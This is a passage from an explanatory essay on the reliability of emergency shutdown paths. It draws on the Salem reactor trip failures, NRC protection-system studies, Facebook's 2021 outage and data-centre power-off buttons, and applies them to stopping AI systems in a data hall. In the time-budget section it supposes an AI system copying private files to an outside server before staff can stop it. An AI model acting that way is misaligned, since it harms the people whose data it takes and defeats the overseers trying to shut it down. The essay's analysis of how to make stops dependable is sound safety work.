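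*Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions earlier cases in which one breaker of such a pair had failed while the other worked. A case like that is a reason to suspect that the working breaker is also close to failing if failures have a shared cause, but not if they are independent.

The NRC later analysed the two events with a model that allows for this. The model gives the first breaker's half of the system a failure probability of 0.0015. If that half fails, the probability that the other half also fails is 0.19 rather than 0.0015.

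This dependence slightly reduces the benefit of a second breaker in series at the hall. Independent breakers would cut failure on demand from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. If the second breaker sticks in 19 per cent of the cases in which the first one does, the figure is only slightly higher, at 0.12 per cent. The difference is larger if the company also buys the automatic trigger considered earlier. Failure on demand would then fall to 0.002 per cent with independent breakers, but only to 0.02 per cent, ten times as high, with Salem's degree of dependence. Shared causes of failure therefore matter much more to an operator who wants an excellent off-switch than to one who wants a reasonable one.

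### What the regulator changed

The safety analysis for Salem did not rely on the shunt-trip, the part that had stopped the reactor, and regulations did not require the shunt-trip to meet the standards for safety equipment. The regulator fined the plant's owners $850,000, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* describes as the agency's largest fine up to that time.

In July 1983, the NRC sent *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), also known as Generic Letter 83-28, to every company operating or building a commercial reactor. It required the owners of pressurised-water reactors with trip breakers to let the automatic signal energise the shunt-trip as well. It also called for preventive maintenance and testing of the breakers, tests after repairs, and procedures for understanding the cause of every unplanned shutdown before restarting.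 The last requirement addressed the mistake of 22 February, when the successful manual trip had hidden the failure of the automatic one. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) later withdrew the requirements to life-test the breakers and replace them periodically.

The change to the shunt trip gave the automatic signal a second actuator that worked on the opposite principle. Judging from later data, this change and better maintenance appear to have worked. NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, which covers 1984 to 1995, reports that the breaker problems of the early 1980s no longer dominated the risk.

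The largest contributor to the estimated failure probability was now a component one step before the coils. In the Westinghouse design that the NRC analysed, an electronic card in each half of the system both cuts the current to the undervoltage coil and triggers the shunt-trip. If a shared fault disables both cards, none of the coils operates, even though they are of different types. This event accounted for 46 per cent of the estimate. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, but the reactor was shut down at the time and staff found the fault before restarting it.

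### What an operator adds to an automatic system

The NRC published similar studies for each of the four companies that had designed American reactors. The studies estimate how often shutdown would fail on demand, both with the automatic system alone and with an operator who can also press a manual switch. They are an unusually direct test of whether a second trigger works when the first fails.

The studies generally assume that the operator fails to press the switch in 1 emergency in 100. If the manual switch shared nothing with the automatic system, adding the operator would therefore prevent 99 per cent of the system's failures. The studies' estimates of the share prevented vary widely.

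| Reactor design | Failures per million demands, automatic system only | With a manual switch as well | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 22 | 5.5 | 75% |
| General Electric | 5.8 | 2.6 | 55% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Oconee type | 0.78 | 0.0087 | 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse | 1.6 | 0.84 | 48% |
| Combustion Engineering, Group 1 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 13% |
| Combustion Engineering, Group 4 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 78% |

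Only the Oconee type gets the full benefit. The NRC's breakdown of the Westinghouse figures shows where the rest of it can go.

| Part of the Westinghouse system | Failures per million demands, automatic only | With a manual switch as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and the channels that process their signals | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Logic, including the electronic cards | 13 | 0.13 |
| Breakers | 1.6 | 1.6 |
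| Control rods | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The manual switch bypasses the electronic cards, so it removes 99 per cent of the failures in the logic. It doesn't help when breakers or rods stick, because a manual shutdown also depends on both working. It helps only partly when sensors fail, because the operator has a separate wire to the breaker but relies on much of the same information as the automatic system. The control room may then show no sign that anything is wrong, and the NRC assumes that the operator fails to act half the time in such cases.

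The operator's manual signal helps less in General Electric's reactors. NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* explains that this signal passes through some of the same relays as the automatic one and relies on the same valves to move the rods. In 1984, those valves had a common-cause failure when an unsuitable seating material affected all of them in a plant.

Both Babcock & Wilcox designs have a second, electronic means of dropping rods alongside the breakers, but they differ in which rods each means releases. According to NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*, the breakers in the Oconee type release one group of rods and the electronic trip releases another. At Davis-Besse, both means release all the rods, so a fault that jams the rods defeats both.

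The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* attributes about 99 per cent of the estimated failures in that company's designs to common causes. The share is 95 per cent for Westinghouse and at least 99 per cent for the other two companies. Random failures of separate parts contribute almost nothing to the estimates, as expected in systems with so many duplicates. Across the industry, the NRC traced about 80 per cent of common-cause events to wear or to parts drifting out of specification, and only 6 per cent to human error. Most common-cause events involved parts that had deteriorated but not failed completely.

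The exact figures warrant caution. Westinghouse reactors had no complete failure of the automatic system in 1,845 unplanned shutdowns between 1984 and 1995. Even with 3,262 tests added, that record let the NRC support only an estimate of about 1 failure in 10,000. The lower figure of 22 in a million comes from a fault tree that combines data about individual components, so it depends on the tree being right. The period also begins just after Salem, so the record excludes the failure there.

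The operator's 1 per cent failure rate is also an assumption. When the NRC analysed Salem, it assumed that operators would fail to shut down the reactor in 10 per cent of such cases. Using 10 per cent in the Westinghouse study would raise the figure with a manual switch from 5.5 to about 7 per million, and the operator would still be well worth having. The relative sizes of the benefits are probably more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, because they depend mainly on which parts the two triggers share.

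### When the new path weakens the old one

A new trigger can be less useful than it looks, and it can also do harm if installing it changes the existing shutdown path.

Suppose the hall's owners want a single log of every emergency stop. They install a controller that receives both the remote command and the signal from a new button in the hall, and they remove the handle from the breaker. The controller, K, fails with probability 0.01. People reach the button as often as they used to reach the handle, so H stays at 0.05. Either command now needs the controller:

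B + K + H × R = 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.012

The shutdown fails on 1.2 per cent of demands. This is six times the rate with the separate handle and remote trigger, but still much lower than the 5.1 per cent the hall had with only a handle, so the owners could reasonably call the project an improvement.

The same equipment has a different effect at a site where trained staff sit next to the breaker day and night. Suppose they miss only 1 emergency in 200, so H is 0.005.

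| Arrangement | Thinly staffed hall (H = 0.05) | Fully staffed hall (H = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Handle only | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Handle and separate remote trigger | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| Button and remote trigger through one controller | 1.2% | 1.1% |

At the staffed site, adding a second trigger nearly doubled the chance that the hall will not stop, from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. This is because the handle now depends on a controller that fails once in 100 demands, while the staff who pull it fail only once in 200. If the owners had left the handle as it was and added the remote trigger separately, the chance would have fallen to 0.11 per cent.

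In general, the combined arrangement beats the handle alone only if K is less than H × (1 − R). Since R is small, the controller has to fail less often, roughly, than the people do. So the more reliable the existing manual control is, the more reliable any equipment placed in its path has to be.

These figures still make the new button look more reliable than it is, because they leave out the shunt-trip coil and its power supply. The button needs both, whereas a person pulling the handle needed neither. Including them raises the shared-controller figures to about 1.7 per cent at the thinly staffed site and 1.6 per cent at the other. The organisational theorists Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan argue more broadly that added safety devices make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. But the controller makes shutdown less reliable even without such complexity, because it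 is one more part that has to work.

### When Facebook lost its own network

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's entire backbone, the private network linking its data centres, and engineers could no longer reach the network they had to repair (Facebook, 2021). The command was meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

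The failure then spread to the internet's directory of Facebook's addresses. Smaller Facebook sites answer requests for those addresses, and each automatically stops advertising itself if it loses contact with the data centres. This rule makes sense for a single faulty site, since lost contact usually means that something is wrong with the site. This time nothing was wrong with the sites, but they all lost contact at once and withdrew, so nobody outside could find Facebook's servers even though the directory machines were still running.

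The engineers' usual remote access ran over the network that was down, and many of their internal diagnostic tools needed the directory. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main network fails, was down as well. Facebook does not explain why, so it is unclear which dependency the engineers had overlooked. The backup connection failed when it was needed, even though Facebook has vast experience of running networks.

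Facebook's engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the machines hard to alter, even in person. Facebook considered this tradeoff worthwhile because better security helps every day, while an outage like this one should be rare.

The engineers were trying to restart a service, not stop one, but a remote stop command would have needed the same connections. While those connections were down, anyone wanting to shut down a program in one of those data centres would have had to rely on people on site. The security measures would have slowed those people too, and an emergency stop may have to happen within minutes.

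Suppose a new lock on the breaker room in the fully staffed hall raises H from 0.005 to 0.05. While the remote trigger works normally, failure on demand rises from 0.11 to 0.2 per cent, which the owners may consider acceptable. When the network is down and the handle is the only trigger left, it rises from 0.6 to 5.1 per cent.

### Making the paths different

The usual remedy for shared causes is diversity, which means building the paths so that the same fault is unlikely to disable both. They can work on different physical principles, come from different suppliers, use different power supplies or take different routes through the building. Each difference protects against only some causes. A second network cable from another manufacturer protects against a manufacturing defect in the first, but a fire could destroy both if they run through the same corridor. A radio link would avoid the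 corridor but would still fail if both routes required the same password and it expired.

An added trigger can help a lot when the likely cause of failure in the existing ones does not affect it. In the version of the hall where a corridor fire can block the handle and cut the network cable, failure on demand is 0.39 per cent. The owners are considering an automatic trigger that fails 2 per cent of the time. If its cable runs through the same corridor, failure on demand falls to 0.30 per cent. If it sits in the hall with its own wiring and the fire cannot affect it, failure on demand falls to 0.11 per cent. The trigger is equally reliable in isolation in both cases, but it prevents about three times as many missed stops when it is outside the corridor.

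The manual handle is a good example of diversity. It works without a network, a login, a coil or a control supply, and a software fault cannot affect it. When the owners replaced the handle with a button, they gave up the hall's most unusual shutdown path for one that resembled the other one.

Between 1984 and 1986, the NRC introduced requirements for separate, diverse equipment to limit the consequences if a reactor's main shutdown system failed, even though the changes after Salem were already improving that system.

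Using two kinds of breaker makes maintenance harder. It requires two sets of spare parts and staff who understand both kinds, and a crew that rarely works on one kind may maintain it badly.

A second trigger also has limits that more money may not remove. Salem's two coils worked on opposite principles but still had to open the same breaker. Westinghouse operators had their own switch but depended on sensors that also fed the automatic system. Two stop systems can also share an oversight that no wiring diagram shows. If one engineer writes the rules for both and does not foresee a particular emergency, both may wait for a condition that never occurs, even if different companies built them.

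Analysts tend to look for shared causes of failure among components that are visibly alike. According to a report on the NRC's risk models, the most common approach is to group redundant components within the same system, such as the matching valves on a pair of pumps. Analysts using this approach would have identified the dependency between Salem's breakers, but they would be less likely to notice one between two systems that look unrelated. For example, a remote trigger and the lock on a door leading to the shutdown handle might both need the company network.

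## False shutdowns and loss of signal

Separating a new trigger from the old ones helps it prevent missed stops, but doesn't make it less likely to shut down the hall when nothing is wrong. Suppose someone accidentally knocks the imaginary hall's handle open 0.01 times a year, and the remote path misfires 0.1 times a year, for instance because an operator selects the wrong hall on a screen. Either mistake cuts the power, so the hall has 0.11 false shutdowns a year, eleven times as many as with the handle alone.

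### Why the rates add up

A single misfiring trigger is enough to cause a false shutdown, so the fault tree joins the triggers with an OR gate. Each new trigger, however reliable, therefore adds its own false shutdowns to the total. Adding an automatic trigger with 0.2 false shutdowns a year, the illustrative rate in the first break-even calculation, would bring the total to 0.31 a year.

| Triggers | Failure on demand | False shutdowns a year |
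|---|---|---|
| Handle | 5.1% | 0.01 |
| Handle and remote | 0.2% | 0.11 |
| Handle, remote and automatic | 0.1% | 0.31 |

If an emergency occurs once every ten years, the remote trigger prevents 0.0049 missed stops a year and adds 0.1 false shutdowns a year. It is worth having if a missed stop does more than about 20 times as much harm as a false shutdown. The earlier figure was 41 because it was based on twice as many false shutdowns.

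*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of respondents to a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. If a false shutdown costs the hall roughly $100,000, the remote trigger pays for itself when a missed stop would cost more than about $2 million. The automatic trigger, as the third one, pays for itself only when a missed stop would cost more than about $200 million.

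The harm from a false shutdown also depends on what the AI system is doing. Donnellan and colleagues note that operators of AI training sites already stop and restart their runs repeatedly to deal with failed components, so they may lose only the work since the last saved copy if there is one more interruption. Shutting down a model that other companies have built into their daily work could be more disruptive. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a kill switch could cause economic harm "if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards".

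### Requiring commands to agree

An operator can add shutdown paths without taking on all of their false shutdowns by requiring several commands to agree before the system stops, which engineers call voting. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two commands stops the system. Two-out-of-two requires both, and two-out-of-three requires any two of three.

If the paths fail on demand independently, each with probability p, a one-out-of-two vote fails with probability p², because both paths must fail. A two-out-of-two vote fails if either path does, with probability 2p − p². A two-out-of-three vote fails if at least two paths do, with probability 3p² − 2p³. The table applies these formulas to remote commands at the hall, where p is 0.02 and the handle still works by itself.

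| Rule for the remote commands | Remote stop fails | Hall fails to stop | False shutdowns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single command | 2.0% | 0.20% | 0.11 |
| One out of two | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.21 |
| Two out of two | 4.0% | 0.30% | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.01 |

Requiring two independent remote commands removes almost all false shutdowns except those caused by an occasional knock on the handle. It also raises failure on demand from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, or one more missed stop in 1,000 emergencies. With an emergency every ten years, the hall avoids about 1,000 false shutdowns for each additional missed stop. The ratio is this high only because the handle makes up for most remote failures. In a hall without a handle, failure on demand would rise from 2.1 to 4.1 per cent, and the ratio would fall to about 50 to one.

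Two-out-of-three voting needs three complete remote paths and something to count the votes, though it seems to combine the advantages of both other arrangements. For two-out-of-two, an electrician can wire two contacts in series, so that current reaches the shunt-trip coil only when both close. Two-out-of-three needs more contacts or a small controller, which can also fail. If the three paths share the coil and its power supply, failure on demand rises from 0.11 to 0.13 per cent, so sharing these parts adds little risk as long as the handle doesn't need them.

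The last column of the table depends heavily on false commands being independent. If staff notice and clear a false command within a day, two independent ones would coincide about once in 18,000 years. That figure is unreliable because a shared cause would almost certainly produce both commands sooner. For example, two operators watching the same faulty alarm could each send a false command over a separate network. If a tenth of false commands had a shared cause, such a cause would shut down the hall about every 100 years, doubling its total from 0.01 to 0.02 shutdowns a year.

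Voting applies to breakers as well as commands. The two breakers at Salem were in a one-out-of-two arrangement, so either could shut the reactor down alone. This arrangement protects well against a stuck breaker, but it also meant that either breaker could shut the reactor down by opening accidentally.

### How the red button got into the computer room

Data-centre operators have decades of experience with false shutdowns caused by the emergency power-off (EPO) button. The main American rules for the button are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt as law. The code calls the button a remote control because the breaker it opens may be in another room, though the person pressing it is usually on site.

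TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) traces the EPO requirement to a 1959 fire in a Pentagon computer room. The room had no sprinklers, and the fire, fed by magnetic tape, burned for more than five hours and caused $30 million in damage. According to Richard Schlosser, an engineer who spent a week searching old codes in a library, Congress then asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to write rules for protecting data centres.

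Sean Donelan, a network engineer, gives a different origin for the button in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (2021). He writes that IBM published building specifications for its mainframe rooms in the 1950s and wanted to use wiring methods that the ordinary rules did not allow. The button was introduced with those methods. Insurers also wanted to protect computers that could cost more than the building around them. Schlosser's search is better evidence for when the rule appeared, but Donelan's account better explains why the code connects a power button with the choice of cables.

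EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018) links the emergency power-off requirement to relaxed wiring rules. Many computer rooms have a raised floor, with cooling air and cables sharing the space underneath. The ordinary rules restrict which cables and conduits may run through such an air space and require them to be securely fastened. Article 645 relaxes these rules, which makes it much easier to rearrange equipment but increases the fire risk. In return, section 645.10 requires "an approved means" of disconnecting power to all the electronic equipment in the room or a marked zone, as well as a way to turn off the ventilation and close the fire dampers.

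A company that follows the ordinary wiring rules therefore doesn't need the button, though Donelan says that most people, including licensed electricians, believe it does. The code's old wording probably encouraged this belief. An article in the trade magazine EC&M explains that until 2011 the code said Article 645 "shall apply" when certain conditions were met, which readers took to mean that every computer room had to meet them. The code now says the article "shall be permitted".

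### Accidental presses

The button has to be easy for a firefighter to find and use, which also makes it easy to press by accident. King, in *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure*, warns that people sometimes mistake it for the button that opens the door. In replies to Donelan, one engineer recalls a maintenance crew that backed into an uncovered button while carrying drywall. Another recalls an operator who stood in front of a mainframe to protect it from visiting schoolchildren, then leaned back onto the button. A third worked for a company whose owner misread "emergency power off" as "emergency power-off" because of a smudge on the label. These anecdotes don't establish how often such mistakes happen.

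A better-documented case occurred in the control centre of the New York City subway on 29 August 2021. Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* gives the times from two engineering firms' investigations. At 8:25 p.m. the utility supply voltage dipped, and several pieces of mechanical equipment soon stopped. At 9:06 somebody pressed an emergency power-off button, cutting power to everything connected to one distribution unit. Staff reset the breakers at 10:30, and all systems were back to normal at 11:15.

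About half the trains in service stopped. Newsday reported that the outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains, and that many climbed down onto the tracks, so emergency crews had to search the tunnels before service could resume. The head of the transit authority told CBS News that someone appeared to have pressed the button by accident. Investigators had no witness and inferred from equipment logs and the manufacturer's assessment that the button had been pressed. They also found that it had no protective cover.

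Staff did not reset the breakers until 84 minutes after the button was pressed. One of the firms blamed a poorly organised maintenance department and the lack of a proper system for monitoring the power distribution. Confirmation, the last stage of the shutdown path, also matters after a false shutdown, because staff who cannot tell what has stopped, or why, will take longer to restart it.

### What the outage surveys can and cannot show

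The most widely available figures on accidental presses come from Ponemon Institute's *National Survey on Data Center Outages* (2010), which questioned 453 people responsible for American data centres. Of the four fifths who knew the causes of at least some of their unplanned outages over the previous two years, 51 per cent cited "accidental EPO/human error". Only two kinds of battery-backup problem were cited more often. When Ponemon repeated the survey in 2013, the figure was 48 per cent, according to EC&M's *Ponemon Survey Finds Data Center Outages Still an Issue*.

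The survey grouped accidental presses of the button with all other human error, so it doesn't show how many respondents reported one. At most, about 41 per cent did so over two years (51 per cent of four fifths), and the real share is probably much lower. At 0.11 false shutdowns a year, the hall would have about a 20 per cent chance of at least one in the same period. That is below the survey's upper limit, so the illustrative figure is not absurd. Emerson Network Power, a supplier of data-centre power equipment, sponsored the survey.

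The EC&M article on the 2011 code goes further, claiming that the buttons had caused disruptions almost ten times as often as they had been used legitimately. It cites data from the Uptime Institute, the data-centre association AFCOM and other industry studies, but gives no counts. One of its two writers managed codes and standards for Schneider Electric, and AFCOM and Uptime had campaigned to relax the rule. Even if the claim is right, it does not show whether the buttons were worth having. If a button always worked and were the only way to cut the power in a fire, ten false shutdowns per real use would be acceptable whenever a missed stop did more than ten times the harm of a false shutdown. If staff would have cut the power some other way in nine fires out of ten, a missed stop would have to do more than 100 times the harm.

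Newer data suggest that other causes of outages matter more than accidental presses of the button. In the 2026 survey that Donnellan and colleagues analyse, 129 respondents chose up to three common causes of their power-related outages. They most often chose failures of battery backup, transfer switches and generators, and the button is not among the seven causes shown. Accidental presses may have become rare, or respondents may have counted them under failed controls or human error.

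The same analysis found that the share of outages blamed on fire suppression had risen by six percentage points in a year, perhaps partly because systems went off by accident. Such an accident can automatically trigger a false shutdown of the computers. EC&M explains that NFPA 75, the fire standard for computer rooms, calls for cutting power to all electronic equipment when a system floods the room with extinguishing gas, unless the site's risk analysis shows that it needs continuous power.

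### The code change of 2011

Industry campaigners began working on the rule in 2007. Schlosser told TechTarget that firefighters saw giving up the switch at the door as "a big step backwards from a life safety perspective", so the campaigners offered them alternatives instead of opposing the requirement outright. The 2011 code contains two such alternatives.

The first lets a site move its buttons from the exit doors to any approved place that authorised staff and emergency crews can reach easily, such as a guarded security centre. The code also explicitly allows extra protection against accidental use. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* notes that installers had long fitted breakaway locks for this purpose.

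The second lets some sites do without the buttons. They must run what the code calls a critical operations data system, which needs to operate continuously for reasons of public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. They must also have:

- an approved procedure for cutting the power and airflow
- qualified staff available at all times to advise emergency crews
- smoke detection
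- suitable fire suppression
- approved cables under any raised floor.

The term "business continuity" could apply to almost any large data centre, though the local authority has to agree that it does. According to a post on The Building Code Forum, the 2026 edition keeps the intent of Article 645 but moves some of its wording.

Some engineers avoid Article 645 altogether. Donelan says he designed data centres with ordinary wiring, water sprinklers and no emergency power-off button, and that technology companies around the world copied the design. He says it "seemed to be more reliable", but gives no figures.

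These changes reduce false shutdowns by making the stop depend more on staff who know the site. That may be a good trade-off for a fire, since trained people can cut power to the burning part and leave the rest running. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to stop an AI system within seconds, because they may have to get into a locked room, or rely on a written procedure and a technician who knows which breakers to open, rather than press a button by the door.

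### Should silence mean stop or continue?

The false shutdowns described so far began when a person or a system sent a command by mistake. They can also happen because a designer chose to treat the loss of a signal as a command to stop.

The two breaker coils are the simplest example. If the wire breaks, a shunt-trip leaves the hall running, while an undervoltage release stops it. A heartbeat works like the undervoltage release but over a network, so a person can stop the system by stopping the heartbeat. OpenAI's 30-second rule applies the same default to its staff.

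A heartbeat's designer must choose how many missing messages to tolerate. Nitzberg suggests sending each chip a message every minute, or 525,600 messages a year. If the network lost one message in 10,000 at random, a chip that stopped at the first missing message would stop falsely about 53 times a year. A chip that waited for two missing messages in a row would stop falsely about once in 190 years, but an intended stop would take up to a minute longer.

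Networks often lose messages in groups. If messages are sent once a minute, a link that fails for five minutes loses about five in a row, and a chip that stops after two missed messages would shut down. To survive such a fault, the chip would have to wait for more than five missed messages before stopping, and an AI system that somebody wants to stop could do a lot in that time.

The heartbeat also has to pass through the equipment that a real stop command would need. Suppose the company replaces the shunt-trip with an undervoltage release and has the operator's console send a heartbeat that keeps the release energised. A frozen console, a broken network link, a dead supply or a burnt-out coil would then open the breaker. An expired password would go undetected, because the console would keep sending its heartbeat even when the operator could not log in. A frozen screen would also go undetected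 if a separate program kept sending the heartbeat.

### What a fail-safe default costs the hall

The four faults that this heartbeat reveals account for 0.016 of the remote path's 0.02 probability of failure, or four fifths. They no longer cause missed stops, because the hall goes dark as soon as they occur. The remaining 0.004 comes from expired passwords. Failure on demand becomes:

0.001 + 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0012

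This is 0.12 per cent, down from 0.2. But each outage of the remote path now causes a false shutdown. If the probabilities are the share of time that each part is out of order, the four visible faults take up 1.6 per cent of the year, or almost six days. If an average fault lasts a day, the hall has about six false shutdowns a year, compared with one every nine years before.

Stopping by default prevents fewer than one missed stop in 1,000 emergencies. With an emergency every ten years, it is worthwhile only if a missed stop does about 73,000 times as much harm as a false shutdown. If each false shutdown costs $100,000, a missed stop would have to cost about $7 billion. Some people who worry about AI systems would readily accept that figure, but few owners of ordinary data halls would.

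The company could instead treat the missing heartbeat as an alarm and send a guard to stand beside the breaker until technicians repair the fault. Suppose the guard arrives quickly and, like the trained staff in the fully staffed hall, misses only 1 emergency in 200.

| Response when the heartbeat stops | Failure on demand | False shutdowns a year |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, with nobody told | 0.20% | 0.11 |
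| Stop the hall | 0.12% | About 6 |
| Continue, with a guard at the handle | 0.13% | 0.11 |

Sending a guard provides almost all the benefit with none of the extra false shutdowns, but it works only if somebody can reach the handle soon after each fault. It would not work for faults that last an hour and occur 140 times a year, or for a building with no staff nearby. A designer could combine the two responses by sending a guard and stopping the hall only if nobody arrives within, say, 15 minutes.

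A default to stop is much more valuable in a hall without a handle, where it would cut failure on demand from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent and lower the break-even ratio to about 3,700. It also makes more sense for a training run that staff can resume with little loss than for a model that a hospital is using.

Losing contact with a system is weak evidence that the system is dangerous. In 2017, safety officials ended a Rocket Lab test flight after losing data from a rocket that was flying normally. Facebook's smaller sites were also working normally when they lost contact and withdrew from the internet in 2021. If a hundred data halls were set to shut down whenever they lost the signal from one heartbeat server, a fault in that server or an attack on it could stop them all at once. AI chips that stop working unless somebody renews their licences pose a similar problem over a longer period.

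### Rules for wireless emergency stops

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, requires wirelessly controlled machines, such as factory cranes, to stop automatically if they receive no valid control signal within a specified time. The standard exempts a machine that is carrying out a preprogrammed task out of radio range, if no hazard can arise.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, also requires at least one emergency stop device to be permanently available on the machine, so that the operator can still stop it if the portable control is lost or its battery dies. The standard also addresses red buttons that look usable but aren't connected, since pressing one in an emergency could waste critical seconds. One remedy is a button that lights up red only while it is active.

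Emergency stop standards allow either an immediate power cut or a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest and then loses it. An AI system that stopped receiving its heartbeat signal could likewise save its work and hand over control of any vehicle before the breaker opened. This would make false shutdowns less harmful, though not less frequent. A timer outside the AI system would have to enforce the final power cut, because a program that hung while saving its work could otherwise delay it indefinitely.

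### How false stops lead to bypassing

The calculations so far assume that staff leave the mechanism switched on. With the fail-safe heartbeat, the hall's staff would see about 60 false shutdowns for every real emergency, and most staff would probably never see a real one. To them, the mechanism would seem to turn off the computers for no reason, and the natural response would be to bypass it by changing the wiring or software so that its command no longer takes effect.

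Trinity Information Services, a healthcare company in Michigan, bypassed the emergency power-off buttons in a data centre after a single false shutdown. Tom Roberts, who managed its data centres, told TechTarget that the company opened the site in spring 2003 with buttons throughout the building. Staff were starting to bring clinical applications online when a button circuit cut the power on Easter Sunday. Roberts took the problem to the local fire marshal, who agreed that the data centre was critical and allowed him to leave the buttons in bypass. After that, a button was supposed to work only if facilities staff had first enabled it.

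Roberts's arrangement was a two-out-of-two vote, because it needed both staff to enable the button and someone to press it. It was better than many bypasses because the fire marshal knew about it. But the building's drawings contained a mistake, and an unrecorded loop of wire led around the bypass, so the button system cut the power again in 2008. The opposite wiring mistake, a bypass that stayed on after staff had turned it off, would have been more dangerous, because there would have been no sign of it until somebody needed the button.

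Bypassing the remote path can easily cancel the benefit of a fail-safe default. The heartbeat reduced the hall's failure on demand from 0.2 to 0.12 per cent, but the figure rises above 0.2 per cent again if staff leave the remote path bypassed for more than about six days a year. It is about 0.5 per cent if they bypass the path for a month a year, and 5.1 per cent, the same as with only the handle, if they never switch it back on.

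Voting can therefore improve safety as well as reduce interruptions. Requiring two remote commands raised failure on demand from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but it still makes the hall more likely to stop in an emergency if misfires of a single command would otherwise lead staff to bypass the remote path for more than about a week a year.

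## People, detection and automatic triggers

Even if staff never bypass a shutdown mechanism, a person or an automatic system still has to notice an emergency and act in time. The imaginary hall's fault tree includes human failures in H, the 5 per cent chance that nobody opens the handle in time, but not in R, the chance that the remote path fails. It therefore overstates the remote trigger's reliability.

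### The time budget

A shutdown prevents harm only if the stages leading up to it take less time than the harm does:

detection + decision + transmission + actuation < time until the harm occurs

Confirmation comes after the stop, so it isn't part of the sum. But if it shows that the stop failed, staff need enough time left to try another way to stop the system.

Suppose an AI system in the hall starts copying private files to an outside server and will finish in 20 minutes. The table gives illustrative times, in minutes, for four responses.

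| Response | Detect | Decide | Transmit and actuate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle, early alarm | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Remote trigger, early alarm | 6 | 6 | Under 1 | About 12 |
| Remote trigger, late alarm | 25 | 6 | Under 1 | About 31 |
| Automatic trigger, early alarm | 6 | 0 | Under 1 | About 6 |

The remote trigger saves the guard's ten-minute walk to the breaker. That is enough when the alarm comes early, but a stop command can't undo the loss if the files are gone before the alarm sounds. The automatic trigger also saves the time a person takes to decide, but it can't act until its sensor detects something.

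### How engineers estimate human failure

Nuclear engineers have methods for estimating the probability of human error. The best known is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. An analyst breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a dial or choosing a switch, looks up an error probability for each step in a table, and adjusts it for stress and other conditions.

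THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) estimates that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an unexpected alarm within 10 minutes about 1 time in 10, within 20 minutes 1 time in 100, and within 30 minutes 1 time in 1,000.

On this curve, the remote trigger has a benefit that was not included in the fault tree. If harm follows 20 minutes after the alarm, a ten-minute walk to the breaker leaves staff ten minutes to understand the problem, and they fail 1 time in 10. With a remote trigger, they have almost the full 20 minutes and fail 1 time in 100. The exact figures are unreliable because they are based largely on expert judgement and describe trained reactor crews. Night staff at a data hall may well do worse.

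SPAR-H, a simpler method that the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and the way the organisation works. For example, high stress doubles the chance of failure, and having barely enough time to act multiplies it by ten.

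The hall's figure for H could come from such a calculation:

- Staff fail to recognise the emergency under high stress: 0.01 × 2 = 0.02
- They recognise it but fail to open the breaker, under high stress and with barely enough time: 0.001 × 2 × 10 = 0.02
- Nobody is in the building: 0.01

These add up to 0.05. The result is sensitive to the conditions the analyst assumes. If the emergency is also moderately complex (a factor of 2) and the written procedure is incomplete (a factor of 20), the factors for recognising it multiply to 80, which would give a probability of 0.8. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H applies a correction that keeps the result below 1. For a starting probability p and a combined factor m, it is:

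p × m / (p × (m − 1) + 1) = 0.8 / 1.79 = 0.45

Staff would then fail to recognise almost half of all emergencies. An incomplete procedure raises the chance of failure far more than stress does here, and procedures for rare events are likely to be incomplete because people have had little chance to try them. SPAR-H has no separate factor for unclear authority, so the analyst would count it under how the organisation works, where the worst rating only doubles the chance of a failed diagnosis. That seems low for a company where nobody on duty knows whether they are allowed to stop an expensive AI system.

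### When two people miss the same emergency

The remote operator may be watching the same alarms as the staff on site. THERP has formulas for such cases, one for each of five levels of dependence between two people. If the first person fails with probability n, the formula gives the chance that the second fails too. The table applies the formulas to the hall, where staff fail to recognise 2 per cent of emergencies. It assumes that the operator notices every emergency that the staff notice.

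| Dependence | Formula | Operator misses it too | Hall fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n | 2% | 0.24% |
| Low | (1 + 19n) / 20 | 6.9% | 0.34% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6n) / 7 | 16% | 0.51% |
| High | (1 + n) / 2 | 51% | 1.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2.2% |

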